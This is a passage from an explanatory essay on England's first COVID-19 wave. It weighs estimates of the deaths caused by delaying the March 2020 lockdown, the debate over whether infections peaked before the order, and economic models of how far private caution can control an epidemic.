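Their claim that the modelling did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal is wrong, since *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021. Their complaint about scenarios is stronger, because the Inquiry criticised ministers for failing to distinguish forecasts from scenarios, which explore what would follow from certain assumptions, and then presented a scenario as an established fact in its own summary. But every estimate of the harm from delay comes from a scenario, so the complaint is a reason to report the assumptions and the range. It does not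 support the idea that the delay was harmless. The Inquiry has not withdrawn the figure.

### Larger estimates from simpler models

Arnold and colleagues also moved the same two measures one week earlier but found a larger effect, with 74 per cent fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths. Acting two weeks earlier would have reduced cases by 93 per cent.

Their results also support Hallett's suggestion that the lockdown could have been shorter. On 1 June, after 69 days of full lockdown, their model has 636 new confirmed cases a day. If the advice and the lockdown had both come a week earlier, cases in the model would have fallen to that level after 35 days of lockdown.

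Other researchers they cite found effects of similar size for the whole UK. Dagpunar estimated 72 per cent fewer deaths, about 28,000, and Dropkin estimated about 30,000 fewer by 9 June. For the United States, they cite an early version of *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, by Pei, Kandula and Shaman. In that version, acting a week earlier would have prevented 57 per cent of reported infections and 54 per cent of reported deaths up to 3 May 2020, and acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89 per cent of both. These figures are for control measures in general, so they don't conflict with Goolsbee and Syverson's finding that stay-at-home orders alone reduced shop visits by only 7 per cent.

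Different growth rates cannot explain much of the gap between 47 and 74 per cent in England. Even with Ferguson's slowest doubling time, 4.2 days, moving everything a week earlier should reduce infections by nearly 70 per cent.

Care homes may account for some of it. Arnold and colleagues assumed 29 deaths for every 100 confirmed cases, regardless of timing, so in their calculation care home deaths fall by the same proportion as cases in the general population. They are more confident in their estimate for hospitals alone, about 21,000 fewer deaths, because shortages of protective equipment and transfers of patients from hospitals drove the outbreaks in care homes.

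The results of Knock and colleagues are also puzzling because, in their model, a week's further delay multiplies deaths by 2.7, but acting a week earlier divides them by only 1.9. The two factors should be about the same if every change in transmission had simply moved a week earlier or later. Something in the model therefore makes the benefit of early action smaller than simple exponential growth would suggest, and 23,000 may be too low for the scenario that Ferguson described.

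### What the order alone might have been worth

All these estimates rely on the assumption, which Arnold and colleagues state openly, that changes in growth "directly resulted from the government's social distancing and lockdown policies". They consider this reasonable because an epidemic is unlikely to slow naturally while most people can still catch the virus. That is a good argument against immunity as the cause, but frightened people can slow an epidemic long before many of them are immune.

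Ferguson acknowledges that people can reduce their contacts spontaneously to avoid risk, and that this may have contributed substantially to reductions in R during the pandemic. He also points out that a single country's data can't separate the effects of measures introduced almost together. For the same reason, the data can't separate the effect of fear from the effects of the measures.

The table uses the daily growth factors from Arnold and colleagues (1.21 at first, then 1.06, then 0.96) to illustrate how much depends on the answer, not to give a new estimate. It assumes that the changes in growth appeared in the test results on 22 March and 3 April, the most likely pair of dates in their analysis, and that the roughly 45,000 deaths by 1 June would have fallen in proportion to cases.

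| What happens a week earlier | Fall in daily cases from early April | Fewer deaths by 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 80% | 33,000 |
| Only the first change | 60% | 26,000 |
| Only the second change, if the order caused all of it | 50% | 17,000 |
| Only the order's share of the second change, if that is half | 29% | 10,000 |
| Only the order's share of the second change, if that is a tenth | 7% | 2,000 |

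The first row is close to the 34,000 that Arnold and colleagues found with a more careful simulation, so the shortcut is accurate enough for this purpose.

The fourth row supposes that half of the second change would have happened on its original date without the order, because of fear, employers or earlier closures. Moving the order then brings only the other half forward. During the extra week cases grow by about 0.9 per cent a day instead of 6, and by the end of it they are 29 per cent lower than they would have been. If nine tenths of the change would have happened anyway, cases still grow by about 5 per cent a day and the reduction is only 7 per cent. (This 7 per cent has no connection with the 7 per cent of American shop visits.)

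The evidence suggests that the government's delay caused well under all of the deaths the claim attributes to it, but doesn't show what share. In the CoMix survey, people reported almost as few contacts just before the prime minister announced the lockdown as just after, which suggests that the stay-at-home order did little to reduce contacts further. If infections were already falling by then, as Wood and colleagues argue, the order wasn't needed to start the decline.

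However, pubs, restaurants and schools had already closed, and Arnold and colleagues count the closure of schools and shops as part of the lockdown. An estimate of what the instruction to stay at home achieved should exclude those closures, and the lower rows of the table are probably the ones to use. If the question is whether the government was late with its whole set of restrictions, the closures count as government action, and the government's share is larger.

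Even the last row implies about 2,000 deaths from a week's delay, because in an epidemic of that size a small share of the slowdown prevents many deaths.

### Whether the advice of 16 March slowed the epidemic

In the illustration, moving only the first change earlier prevents more deaths than moving only the second. Daily growth fell from 21 per cent to 6 per cent at the first change, a larger drop than at the second, when 6 per cent growth became a 4 per cent decline. Much of the argument about delay in England should therefore be about what caused the first change, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to the advice of 16 March.

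The dates in their own analysis cast some doubt on this. The first change appears in cases confirmed between 20 and 23 March, when most tests were of hospital patients. Admission came an average of nine days after infection, so these patients had typically caught the virus around 11 to 14 March, before the prime minister gave the advice. If growth really slowed then, the likelier causes are private fear, employers' decisions, and the 12 March advice for people with symptoms to isolate.

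But the hospital counts suggest that growth had not slowed so early. If new patients had increased by only 6 per cent a day from about 22 March, the total for 23 to 29 March would have been little more than double the previous week's, but it was 3.2 times as high. Correcting for some hospitals' missing figures in the earlier week would lower the multiple only to about 2.9. The early slowdown in confirmed cases may therefore be due to testing, which was changing quickly in mid-March as laboratories switched from travellers to hospital patients.

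A later slowdown would fit the timing of the advice better. Ferguson thinks the measures announced in the week of 16 March may already have been reducing growth in the hospital figures for 23 to 29 March, and that the lockdown probably came too late to affect those figures. He doesn't try to separate people who obeyed the advice from people who would have stayed at home without it, and nobody can do so from the CoMix answers.

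The advice was probably a major cause of the distancing that followed, since the whole country heard on one evening what to avoid and employers had a reason to send staff home, but the size of its effect is unknown. People might have taken less notice of the same advice a week earlier, on 9 March, when the UK had 319 confirmed cases. That seems to have happened in Seattle when the governor declared an emergency in February. The 26,000 in the table is therefore close to the most that earlier advice alone could have achieved, given those growth factors.

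Hallett also suggests that earlier advice might have made the lockdown unnecessary, but this is more speculative. According to Arnold and colleagues' figures, cases were still growing after the advice, though more slowly. Ferguson says we will never know whether a more voluntary approach could have brought R below 1 in Britain. Judging by the local restrictions of October 2020, he thinks largely voluntary measures might have been enough in some areas but not others. By October, though, shops and workplaces had introduced precautions that did not exist in March.

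Slower growth would still have given ministers more time to see whether the advice was working before they decided on a lockdown. At a daily growth factor of 1.06, cases take more than three weeks to grow as much as they do in one week at 1.21.

### Warnings that depended on the government

Ministers could not order the public to become afraid a week earlier, but they and health officials had a great deal of influence over what the public knew.

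For most of February the authorities tested almost nobody except recent travellers and their contacts. On 11 February SAGE recorded that all eight confirmed British cases had caught the virus abroad. Ferguson thought this uninformative, because people normally had to have travelled to get a test. Ten days later he wrote to the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, that the country should act as though sustained transmission had already begun.

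Routine testing of some patients with no travel history started on 25 February, in intensive care units at eight hospitals and through a network of family doctors. Officials expected about 300 samples in the first week. By 4 March the testing had found several cases with no link to travel, which Ferguson remembers as the first definitive evidence that the virus was spreading within the country.

Even then the data reached the modellers slowly and with large gaps. On 13 March the main list contained 745 cases but gave a travel history for only 224. Hospitals already had 350 COVID-19 patients that day, according to incomplete returns, but Ferguson's team did not receive the count until 16 March. Ferguson believes a key reason policy changed so quickly from 13 March was the growing realisation of how many cases the tests had missed.

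That change of policy happened because a few people changed their minds. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a graph on a whiteboard in Downing Street that projected more than 100,000 deaths in hospital corridors if the virus ran its course. On Sunday 15 March the prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, messaged him that the chief scientific adviser now supported what Cummings called "Plan B". The next day, the government advised the public to avoid unnecessary contact.

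The BBC reports that Cummings has since blamed the scientists, who he says "advised us to do almost nothing". The Inquiry also found that government scientists underestimated how quickly the virus was spreading. Both points concern which officials were responsible for the delay. Whichever officials were at fault, someone who kept going to the pub until 16 March could not have known what was on the whiteboard or how many patients were in hospital.

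If the government had tested more people in February, newspapers could have reported more cases sooner, some people and employers could have reacted sooner on their own, and ministers could have had stronger grounds for giving advice earlier. Much of that reaction would have been voluntary, but it would have depended on the government deciding to test people who had not been abroad.

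## Whether infections in England were falling before the lockdown

The estimate that a week's delay caused 23,000 deaths in England comes from a model in which, according to its critics, infections rose until just before the lockdown. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, argues that infections had already peaked by then. If he is right, the stay-at-home order did not cause the first wave to decline. Several epidemic modellers dispute his result, mainly because they doubt that his method can date a peak to within a few days.

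### Working back from deaths

Nobody counted new infections in March 2020, and the number of confirmed cases depended on how many people could get a test. Wood therefore started from deaths, which hospitals recorded by exact date, and looked for the course of earlier infections that best explained them. The result covers only fatal infections.

The method needs to know how long people live between catching the virus and dying of it. For their 2025 paper, Wood and colleagues used data on 24,421 people who had died, mostly in rich countries. On their figures, half of fatal infections last less than about 23 days, but the range is wide, with 95 per cent lasting between 9 and 59 days. The expected number of deaths on day t is then

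deaths(t) = sum over d of [fatal infections(t − d) × p(d)]

where p(d) is the share of fatal infections that last d days. Of the people who died on 10 April, for example, some had caught the virus on 18 March and others in February.

Shifting the curve of deaths back by 23 days isn't enough to date the fall in infections, because the time from infection to death varies, which flattens the curve. If half of fatal infections lasted 15 days and half lasted 35, and new infections stopped completely on 24 March, deaths would halve around 8 April but continue until late April.

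Many different curves of daily infections would fit the deaths about equally well, including some that jump up and down from day to day. Wood chose between them by favouring curves whose growth rate changes gradually. He repeated the calculation with 100 versions of the delay from infection to death, because early estimates of it came from few patients. He also gave each estimated infection a random delay and confirmed that the simulated deaths resembled the real ones.

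Wood found that fatal infections were in substantial decline before 24 March, the first full day of the lockdown. He had reached the same result by early May 2020, using the first 50 days of deaths. He also calculated R, assuming that people became infectious after three days on average and stayed infectious for five. R was below 1 before the lockdown and fell further afterwards, so he doesn't claim that the order had no effect. In Sweden, fatal infections probably peaked only a day or two later than in the UK.

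Wood writes that his analysis does not prove the early peak. Only random testing in March could have done that.

### Symptoms that people remembered

Later evidence came from REACT-2, a survey that tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies. Those who tested positive reported when their symptoms had begun. Wood and colleagues subtracted 5.8 days, the average time from infection to symptoms, from these dates to estimate when people had caught the virus. The estimated infections also peaked before the lockdown, slightly earlier than in the reconstruction from deaths.

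Age may explain the small difference. Most of those who died were old, and older people usually meet fewer others. An epidemic tends to peak later in groups with fewer contacts, so fatal infections may have peaked after infections in general.

The survey is useful because it doesn't depend on deaths, but people's memories may be wrong. They answered after vaccination had begun, at least nine months after the symptoms they were recalling. Some probably also mistook an earlier cold for COVID-19, since the survey shows surprisingly many infections at the very start of the epidemic. Wood and colleagues argue that too few people made this mistake to explain the whole decline before the lockdown.

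A potentially more important mistake is that people who fell ill around the time of the lockdown may have given its date because it was memorable and they couldn't recall the exact day. Symptoms that began on 23 March imply an infection on about 17 March, so these answers could create a false peak in infections several days before the order. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the survey provides no way to rule it out.

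### Models that restrict when transmission can change

In one country after another, cases and deaths rose until the lockdown and then fell, which led many people to think that lockdowns had reversed the rise in infections. Wood and colleagues reply that this pattern would appear even if lockdowns did nothing, because governments impose a lockdown after other measures and only while cases or deaths are still rising. Both figures also lag infections by a week or more, so infections may already be falling when a lockdown begins.

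The other argument came from epidemic models, and Wood and colleagues object to how three of them handle transmission. Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London (2020) studied several European countries together, using a model in which R could change only on the day a government introduced a new measure. The model also favoured a few large changes over several small ones, and gave each measure except lockdown the same effect in every country. Because Britain introduced several measures within days of one another, such a model is likely to attribute most of the fall in R there to one of them. It estimated that British R was around 4 until 23 March and 0.7 afterwards.

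This model also coded Sweden's last measure as a lockdown, which hid some of the most useful evidence in the data, that Sweden's first wave ended without a stay-at-home order. Another Imperial team had predicted about 35,000 deaths in that wave under social distancing short of a full lockdown, but fewer than 6,000 people died.

Flaxman and colleagues also kept R constant during the lockdown, although it should have dipped and then partly recovered. At first, most infected people were at home, where they soon ran out of people to infect. Key workers went on infecting others, and as their infections became a larger share of the total, the average R rose. Wood replaced the steps in R with a smooth curve and left the rest of the model much as it was. With that change, estimated infections began falling before the lockdown.

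Birrell and colleagues (2021), a Cambridge group that advised the government, held transmission constant before the lockdown and let it change every week afterward. Wood and colleagues say the constant rate built rising infections into the model. Knock and colleagues, whose model produced the 23,000 figure, let the trend in transmission change only on selected policy dates.

Wood and Ernst Wit (2021) refitted that model with a more flexible curve, and in the refitted model infections again fell before the lockdown. But Wood and Wit also replaced several fixed rates with values from the papers that Knock and colleagues had cited, and used a simpler estimation method, so the refit doesn't show how much of the difference came from the policy dates alone.

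The Cambridge modellers tested the criticism of their own work by letting transmission change before the lockdown. Daniela De Angelis reported the results in the published discussion of Wood and colleagues' paper, held by the Royal Statistical Society in April 2025. With this change, R fell before the order but stayed well above 1 in England as a whole, and adding data on people's contacts made little difference. When the team also used Wood's delays from infection to death, R fell more sharply, but infections were still rising nationally when the lockdown began.

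| Original model | When transmission could change | Result with more freedom before the lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Flaxman and colleagues | Only when a government introduced a measure | Infections fall before the lockdown (Wood) |
| Knock and colleagues | Trend changes only on selected policy dates | Infections fall before the lockdown (Wood and Wit) |
| Birrell and colleagues | Weekly, but only after the lockdown began | Infections rise nationally until the lockdown (De Angelis) |

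The restriction that Wood and colleagues criticise therefore mattered, but removing it does not always produce an early peak. Both sides now find that transmission fell a good deal before the lockdown order, but they disagree about whether it fell far enough for infections to decline.

### Ten countries

Wood and colleagues applied the same method to ten European countries for which they could get deaths by exact date: Belgium, Denmark, England, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Scotland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. In the first wave, infections peaked at the time of the lockdown only in Belgium. In the other countries, they peaked earlier or fell without a full lockdown.

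The results for R are less striking, because R was clearly below 1 before the first lockdown only in England, Italy and the Netherlands. In most of the other countries it was around 1, so infections were roughly level when the lockdown began. The Dutch case is a weak test of stay-at-home orders, because the Netherlands mostly advised rather than ordered people to stay at home.

Other researchers' findings are mixed. Küchenhoff and colleagues used confirmed cases and a different method, and found that German infections peaked before the first lockdown. Santamaría and Hortal found that growth in Spain slowed substantially before the lockdown, but not enough for infections to fall. Having ten results from Wood and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because any error in the method could affect all of them.

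### How precisely the method can date a peak

Because the method fits a smooth curve, it can't reproduce a sudden fall. If infections had surged until 23 March and then collapsed, it would round off the peak and start the decline too early. Wood tested this with invented data in which infections doubled every three days until the lockdown and then dropped at once to a fifth of their peak. His method put the peak two to three days before the lockdown, when the true peak was one day before.

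He then adjusted the method to allow much sharper bends around the lockdown, which corrected the error in the invented data. When he applied the adjusted method to the real deaths, the most likely peak moved only one day later and still came before the lockdown.

In the discussion of Wood and colleagues' paper, Birrell, Joel Kandiah and De Angelis report a similar test on simulated deaths for two English regions, again with a sudden drop in transmission at the lockdown. The method put the peak in infections four to five days too early. They seem to have used Wood's standard method, not the version that allows sharper bends, and regions have fewer deaths than a country, which makes dating harder. Even so, an error of this size matters because Wood places the peak only several days before the lockdown order.

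But both tests use an extreme case in which nothing slowed the virus until the lockdown. The official advice and the closures came first, and De Angelis's own revised model has R falling before the lockdown. Smoothing probably moved the estimated peak earlier, but by less than the tests suggest.

#### London and the other regions

London's epidemic was ahead of most of the country's and dominated the early national figures. Birrell and his co-authors applied Wood's method to regional deaths and agreed that infections in London had peaked before the lockdown, with R already below 1. De Angelis's model also shows this for London, but not for most other regions.

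The other regional results from Wood's method are hard to interpret. In the South East, for example, estimated infections were falling when the lockdown began, while estimated R was above 1, which is close to a contradiction. Birrell and his co-authors attribute this to smoothing the two curves separately. The mismatch suggests that the method can't reliably distinguish a slow rise from a slow fall over a few days.

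National infections can also peak while they are still growing in most of the country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all infections are in London and falling by 6 per cent a day, while the other half are elsewhere and rising by 3 per cent a day. National infections fall for about eight days, then rise again because London's share has shrunk. An early national peak would therefore not show that every region could have done without further restrictions.

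#### Hospital infections and better treatment

Some of those who died had caught the virus in hospital. They were already ill and probably died sooner after infection than other people. Wood's method dates the peak of infections in the community too early if these deaths peaked before the rest, and too late if they peaked after. Wood could not get data separating the two groups. He argued in 2021 that hospital infections would have to make up quite a high proportion of deaths to change his conclusion.

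That reassurance is weaker now. Wood and colleagues cite a later study that found the share of serious Scottish cases caught in hospital peaked at about 60 per cent. They use this to criticise epidemic models that ignored hospital infections, but it is also a problem for their own reconstruction.

De Angelis raises a related objection. Patients' chances of survival improved during the spring, so a death in April represented more infections than a death in March. Correcting for this would move the peak in all infections later. Wood had checked this and found it could shift the peak by up to a day, which is small but adds to any error from smoothing.

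An early peak in London is well supported, because both sides find it using different models. A national peak before 24 March is plausible, but these objections make it too uncertain to treat as established.

### Lives an order can save after the peak

In his contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response', Oliver Johnson (2025) points out that even if R can fall below 1 without a lockdown, a lockdown can still save many lives by making infections fall faster.

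His example is England's lockdown of early 2021. Daily deaths peaked at 1,328 on 19 January and then fell by about 28 per cent a week. In the next 100 days, 33,773 people died. If deaths had fallen by only 10 per cent a week, about 65,100 people would have died. The slower rate is an assumption, since nobody knows how much people would have mixed without the lockdown. Deaths fall in both cases, but the slower fall results in more than 30,000 additional deaths.

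Most of this benefit comes early, because all but about 1,700 of the actual deaths occurred in the first 60 days. The harms of a lockdown, however, continue for as long as it lasts. Oliver Johnson concludes that short, intense restrictions may be the best strategy, and he agrees with Wood and colleagues that the first lockdown probably went on too long.

De Angelis's team estimated how many deaths the first lockdown prevented by modelling what would have happened if transmission had stayed at its level just before the order. In London, where their model showed infections already falling, they estimated that the lockdown still prevented about 2,700 deaths. For England as a whole, their estimate is 178,000, with a range of 124,000 to 236,000.

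The national figure is much less believable than the one for London. With R above 1, infections in the model keep growing and people don't change their behaviour, even as deaths reach several times their actual number. Many people would surely have become more careful. The figure is therefore an estimate of what would have happened if both the government and the public had stopped responding on 23 March.

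Nicholas Irons disputes the claim that infections in the United States generally peaked before restrictions began. In the discussion of Wood and colleagues' paper, he cites an estimate he made with Adrian Raftery that public health measures saved 860,000 American lives in 2020. The estimate covers masks, testing and workplace closures as well as stay-at-home orders.

How fast infections fell also mattered to hospitals. Kevin Fong and two other doctors point out that 83 per cent of intensive-care beds were occupied in January 2020, before the epidemic, and argue that hospitals needed patient numbers to fall quickly, whether or not infections had peaked.

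Louise Dyson, an epidemic modeller at the University of Warwick, adds that without the government's rules and advice there would have been no financial support for people who stopped working. Those with savings could still have stayed at home, but others might have had to go back to work. Contact could then have risen again after an early peak in infections.

### What an early peak would mean for the cost of delay

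If infections did peak before 24 March, something other than the stay-at-home order started the decline. One possible cause is immunity. Sunetra Gupta, a biologist at Oxford, suggests that the virus may have arrived earlier and been less deadly than most researchers think, so that many people were already immune by March.

Wood and colleagues explain why immunity can slow an epidemic sooner than simple models predict. The people with the most contacts, or the least resistance, tend to catch the virus first, and those who remain are harder to infect. In their model, R equals its starting value multiplied by S to the power λ, where S is the share of people who can still catch the virus and λ measures how much people differ. With a starting R of 3, the epidemic stops growing once two thirds of people have been infected if everyone is alike (λ = 1), but at about 32 per cent if λ is 2.9, an estimate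 they cite for England and Scotland.

Even the lower figure is too high for March 2020. Knock and colleagues' total of 48,600 deaths by July implies roughly 5 million infections if one infection in a hundred was fatal. That is less than a tenth of England's population, and many of those infections came after the peak. Immunity may have contributed a little, but a fall in contact must have caused most of any decline in infections, unless the virus was far less deadly than assumed here.

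The timing also makes official advice a likely cause of any fall before the lockdown. The hospital counts for late March imply that infections were still growing fast in the middle of the month, so they probably didn't peak nationally before the advice of 16 March. If they peaked between then and the lockdown, the peak followed a televised request to the whole country and may have coincided with the closure of pubs and restaurants. Fear and employers' decisions probably contributed too, but death figures can't show how much each contributed.

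Even if infections in England peaked before the lockdown, delay would still have done most of the harm attributed to it. Infections were doubling every four days, so if the advice, the closures, the order and the public reaction had all come a week earlier, the peak would have been more than two thirds lower, whichever of them made infections fall. John Dagpunar, one of the researchers who estimated the deaths caused by the delay, accepts that infections peaked before most European lockdowns, but says governments might still have been right to lock down before the peak if infections had already reached dangerous levels.

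The order alone would account for fewer deaths. Suppose infections were already falling by 3 per cent a day and the order made them fall by 5 per cent a day. If the order had come a week earlier and had the same proportional effect, infections from then on would have been about 14 per cent lower. In a wave that killed 48,600 people, that is still several thousand deaths.

Ministers could not have known on 23 March whether infections had peaked, because deaths and hospital admissions were rising and would have been even if infections had started to fall. Wood and colleagues argue that the government could have found out by testing random samples of the population, as laboratories had been able to detect the virus since January. The first samples for such a survey came on 25 April, more than a month after the lockdown began.

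## Whether private precaution alone can control an epidemic

An epidemic can shrink without a stay-at-home order. Infections in London were probably already falling when the lockdown began, and Sweden's first wave ended without such an order. It is harder to know what would happen if governments did nothing, because every government discussed so far at least gave advice. In most epidemic models that let people choose how many others to meet, people become cautious enough to stop infections from growing, but not enough to eliminate the virus.

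### Why R settles near 1

In the standard epidemic model, which epidemiologists call SIR, everyone is susceptible, infectious or recovered. Each day,

new infections = β × S × I / N

where S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number of infectious people, N is the population and β is the number of people each person meets closely enough to pass on the virus. If a fraction γ of infectious people stop being infectious each day, R is (β / γ) × (S / N).

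If β never changes, infections grow until infectious people mostly meet people who are already immune. The economist John Cochrane (2020), in *An SIR model with behavior*, ran this version with R starting at 5. About half the population was infectious at the peak, nearly everyone caught the virus and 0.8 per cent died. He points out that this didn't happen anywhere, because people cut their contacts long before most of them were immune. He therefore let contacts fall as infections rise:

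log β = log β₀ − α × I / N

Here β₀ is the normal level of contact and α measures how strongly people react. Cochrane chose α so that R would drop from 5 to 0.5 if 0.5 per cent of the population were infectious.

At first hardly anyone is infectious, so people behave normally and infections grow as fast as in the standard model. As infections rise, people meet fewer others and R falls. If R drops below 1, infections decline, going out becomes safer, people relax and R rises again. Infections are steady only when R is 1. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, that happens when

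I / N = ln(R₀) / α

where R₀ is the value of R before anyone changes their behaviour. With Cochrane's numbers, this is about 3,500 infectious people per million. That may sound low, but it means about 700 new infections per million every day and, over a year, nearly 2,000 deaths per million.

If people react five times as strongly, infections settle at a fifth of the level they otherwise would, but R still settles at 1. An R of about 1 therefore shows very little about how careful people are. A careless country can have the same R as a cautious one but five times as many deaths a day.

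Immunity eventually pushes R slightly below 1. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025) proves that if people respond instantly to the number of infections, an epidemic has a single peak and then declines steadily. The decline can be very slow because people become less careful as infections fall. If births keep adding susceptible people, the virus may never disappear. In the main example in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), awareness of the danger lowers the long-run share of people infected from 5.8 to 1.6 per cent, but fatigue then reduces that awareness and people start mixing again.

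Caution can last longer if people copy it from one another. *How complex behavioural contagion can prevent infectious diseases from becoming endemic* (2026) describes a model in which an outbreak leads enough people to adopt a precaution that others keep copying them even as infections fall, and the disease dies out. This happens only for some values of the model's parameters. It also seems more likely for an easy habit, such as washing hands, than for staying away from friends.

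### The danger to other people

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy 30-year-old has a 1 per cent chance of catching the virus at a party. If she catches it, her chance of dying is one in 10,000, so her risk of dying from the party is one in a million. If infected, she would also pass the virus to two other people on average, each of whom would have a 1 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths among them is 0.01 × 2 × 0.01, or 200 in a million.

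*Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic* (Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer, 2020) values the life of a typical COVID-19 victim at about $3.9 million. At that value, the party costs her about $4 in risk and other people about $780. If she values the evening at $50 and considers only her own risk, she goes. The $780 covers only the people she infects directly. They may infect others, though some of those would have caught the virus anyway.

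This $780 is the infection externality. It matters less for the decisions of an 80-year-old whose chance of dying if infected is 10 per cent. His own risk from the same party is 1,000 in a million, five times the risk to the people he would infect directly, so fear for himself is enough to keep him at home. That fits the evidence from Denmark, where closures mainly changed the behaviour of the young.

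In *COVID-19 infection externalities*, Bethune and Korinek argue that self-interested people go out too much because they weigh only their own risk of infection. An infection then costs society more than it costs the infected person, which gives governments a reason to intervene. Real people are less selfish than this, and many stayed home to protect their parents, but they may still not have considered the risk to a stranger's parents.

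*Externality and COVID-19* argues the opposite for some groups. If the young catch the virus quickly, the population reaches herd immunity sooner and frail old people spend less time in danger. This works only if the old can avoid infection in the meantime. Sweden's Corona Commission found that the authorities there had no workable plan to ensure this.

### How many deaths private caution prevents

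Toxvaerd's *Equilibrium Social Distancing* (2020) models people who look ahead but care only about themselves. They start distancing around the peak of the epidemic, once the share of infected people reaches a threshold that depends on their preferences. Their distancing lowers the peak and prolongs the epidemic.

*The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and colleagues, 2021) models people who protect themselves by working and shopping less. Their caution makes the epidemic milder and the recession worse, but they still cut back too little because they don't fully consider whom they might infect. In the model, the best simple containment policy would deepen the recession and save about half a million American lives. Cochrane objects that avoiding work and shopping gives these people very little protection at great economic cost. If people can also meet outdoors or skip the riskiest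 gatherings, private caution can achieve more than it does in the model.

Farboodi and colleagues modelled social activity in general instead. In their model,

R = R₀ × A² × S / N

where A is activity as a fraction of its normal level. If one person goes out 1 per cent more, his own meetings rise by 1 per cent, but if everyone does, meetings rise by about 2 per cent, hence the square. People in the model enjoy social activity, fear infection and don't know whether they are infected. R starts at 3.1, 0.62 per cent of infections are fatal, and the expected wait for a cure is a year and a half.

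| United States, from 13 March 2020 | Peak share infectious | Deaths by 1 July 2020 | Expected cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes behaviour | 31% | 1,925,000 | $21,223 |
| Self-interested caution only | 2.6% | 564,000 | $12,652 |
| Best distancing policy | 0.07% | 5,500 | $8,087 |
| What happened | – | 129,000 | – |

The cost includes deaths and the loss of social life for as long as the epidemic lasts. By these figures, self-interested caution accounts for three quarters of the difference between the 1.9 million deaths in the first row and the 129,000 that occurred. Yet with that caution alone, more than four times as many Americans would have died by July than actually did, so government action still determined whether hundreds of thousands of people lived.

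Farboodi and colleagues attribute the gap between 564,000 and 129,000 to government orders and altruism together, without separating the two. The 564,000 is probably too high an estimate of what would have happened without orders, because activity in the model falls by only 1.6 per cent in the week after 13 March. The real fall was about 30 per cent, before most orders were issued. People may have overestimated their risk or wanted to protect others, and many were responding to school closures, official warnings and employers' decisions.

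The best policy in the model cuts activity by about 40 per cent at once, when hardly anyone is infected, and keeps it low for years unless a cure arrives. Its main benefit is to allow time for a cure to be found. Without one, about as many people would eventually die as under private caution, after a much longer period of distancing. The case for early action therefore depends heavily on the prospect of a vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccinations began in December 2020, sooner than the date expected in the model.

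After the peak, R stays close to 1 both under private caution, where it never falls below 0.935, and under the best policy, where it never falls below 0.996. But the peak share of infectious people is nearly 40 times lower under the best policy, because distancing begins much earlier.

### The case for relying on private adjustment

Some economists think that epidemiologists and governments underestimated how much people would do to protect themselves. Cochrane traces this view to Tomas Philipson and Richard Posner's book on AIDS, *Private Choices and Public Health*. Economists in this tradition treat the spread of a disease as dependent on people's choices, which respond to incentives and information.

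The AIDS epidemic gives their view some support. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, cite an estimate that condoms prevented about 100 million HIV infections between 1990 and 2019. But HIV is an easier case for private precaution. Farboodi and colleagues point out that people seek out their sexual partners but meet strangers on a train whether they want to or not. A careful person can avoid most of the risk of HIV even if others are careless, which is much harder with a virus that spreads through the air.

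Pant and colleagues also tested whether models describe COVID-19 better when they account for people's caution. They fitted death counts from 19 American states and the District of Columbia for March to July 2020, using one model with constant contact and three in which contact fell as deaths rose. Each of the three fitted better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant model underestimated how contagious the virus was and overestimated how many people would eventually catch it. This is good evidence that behaviour changed as deaths rose, but the models don't separate the effect of fear from that of government orders. They also left out places where deaths stayed high after the peak, so their study provides little evidence about whether private caution leaves an epidemic on a plateau.

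In *Macroeconomic dynamics and reallocation in an epidemic*, Krueger, Uhlig and Xie (2022) argue that people can avoid much of the danger without giving up much consumption. Between February and April 2020, Swedish spending in restaurants fell by half, but total consumption fell by only 10 per cent, and grocery spending rose slightly as people ate at home. In the model, the riskiest activities are nine times as infectious as the safest for the same amount of spending, and people switch to safer ones when infections rise. Cochrane quotes an early version of the paper, in which this switching prevented more than 80 per cent of the deaths that occurred in the first year of a model without it.

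The published model by Krueger and colleagues follows Swedish deaths through both waves of 2020 and early 2021, but only if they assume that infection is easier in winter. They fitted it to Sweden, where, as they acknowledge, the authorities gave a great deal of advice, so the private choices in the model include people's responses to that advice. The model also assumes that workers can change jobs easily, such as from waiting at tables to delivering food. A draft by Krueger and colleagues implied that Swedish deaths would level off below 800 per million, but by the end of 2023 Sweden had recorded more than three times as many, some of them from later variants. Even in their model, relying on private choice alone may cause unnecessary deaths, because a planner who knew who was infected could do better by keeping those people apart from everyone else.

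*Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19* (Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha, 2020) provides the widest evidence for private adjustment. It compares the growth of daily deaths in many countries and American states. Growth rates differed widely at first, but they fell close to zero within 20 to 30 days of a place's 25th death and then stayed around zero or below, which implies an R of about 1 almost everywhere. If places with very different rules had such similar results, the rules may have mattered less than people thought. Atkeson and colleagues warned that studies which ignore this pattern may overstate the effect of mandates.

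The published version, Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2024), is more cautious. In it, growth rates still fell quickly everywhere, but then "fluctuated substantially around 0%", and differences between places remained large. Its abstract doesn't mention mandates.

An R near 1 also doesn't show whether individuals or governments were responding to the epidemic. Cochrane notes that his equation could equally describe governments that tighten rules when infections rise and relax them when infections fall. Two places with the same growth rate can still have very different numbers of deaths, depending on how many people were infected when growth stopped.

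In England, however, R fell to about 0.7 by mid-April 2020, according to the model behind the estimate of 23,000 deaths, well below the 0.935 that self-interested caution reaches in Farboodi and colleagues' model. Closures and the stay-at-home order could explain the difference, but so could frightened people reacting to death counts that were still rising after infections had started to fall.

### When a small extra cut stops an epidemic

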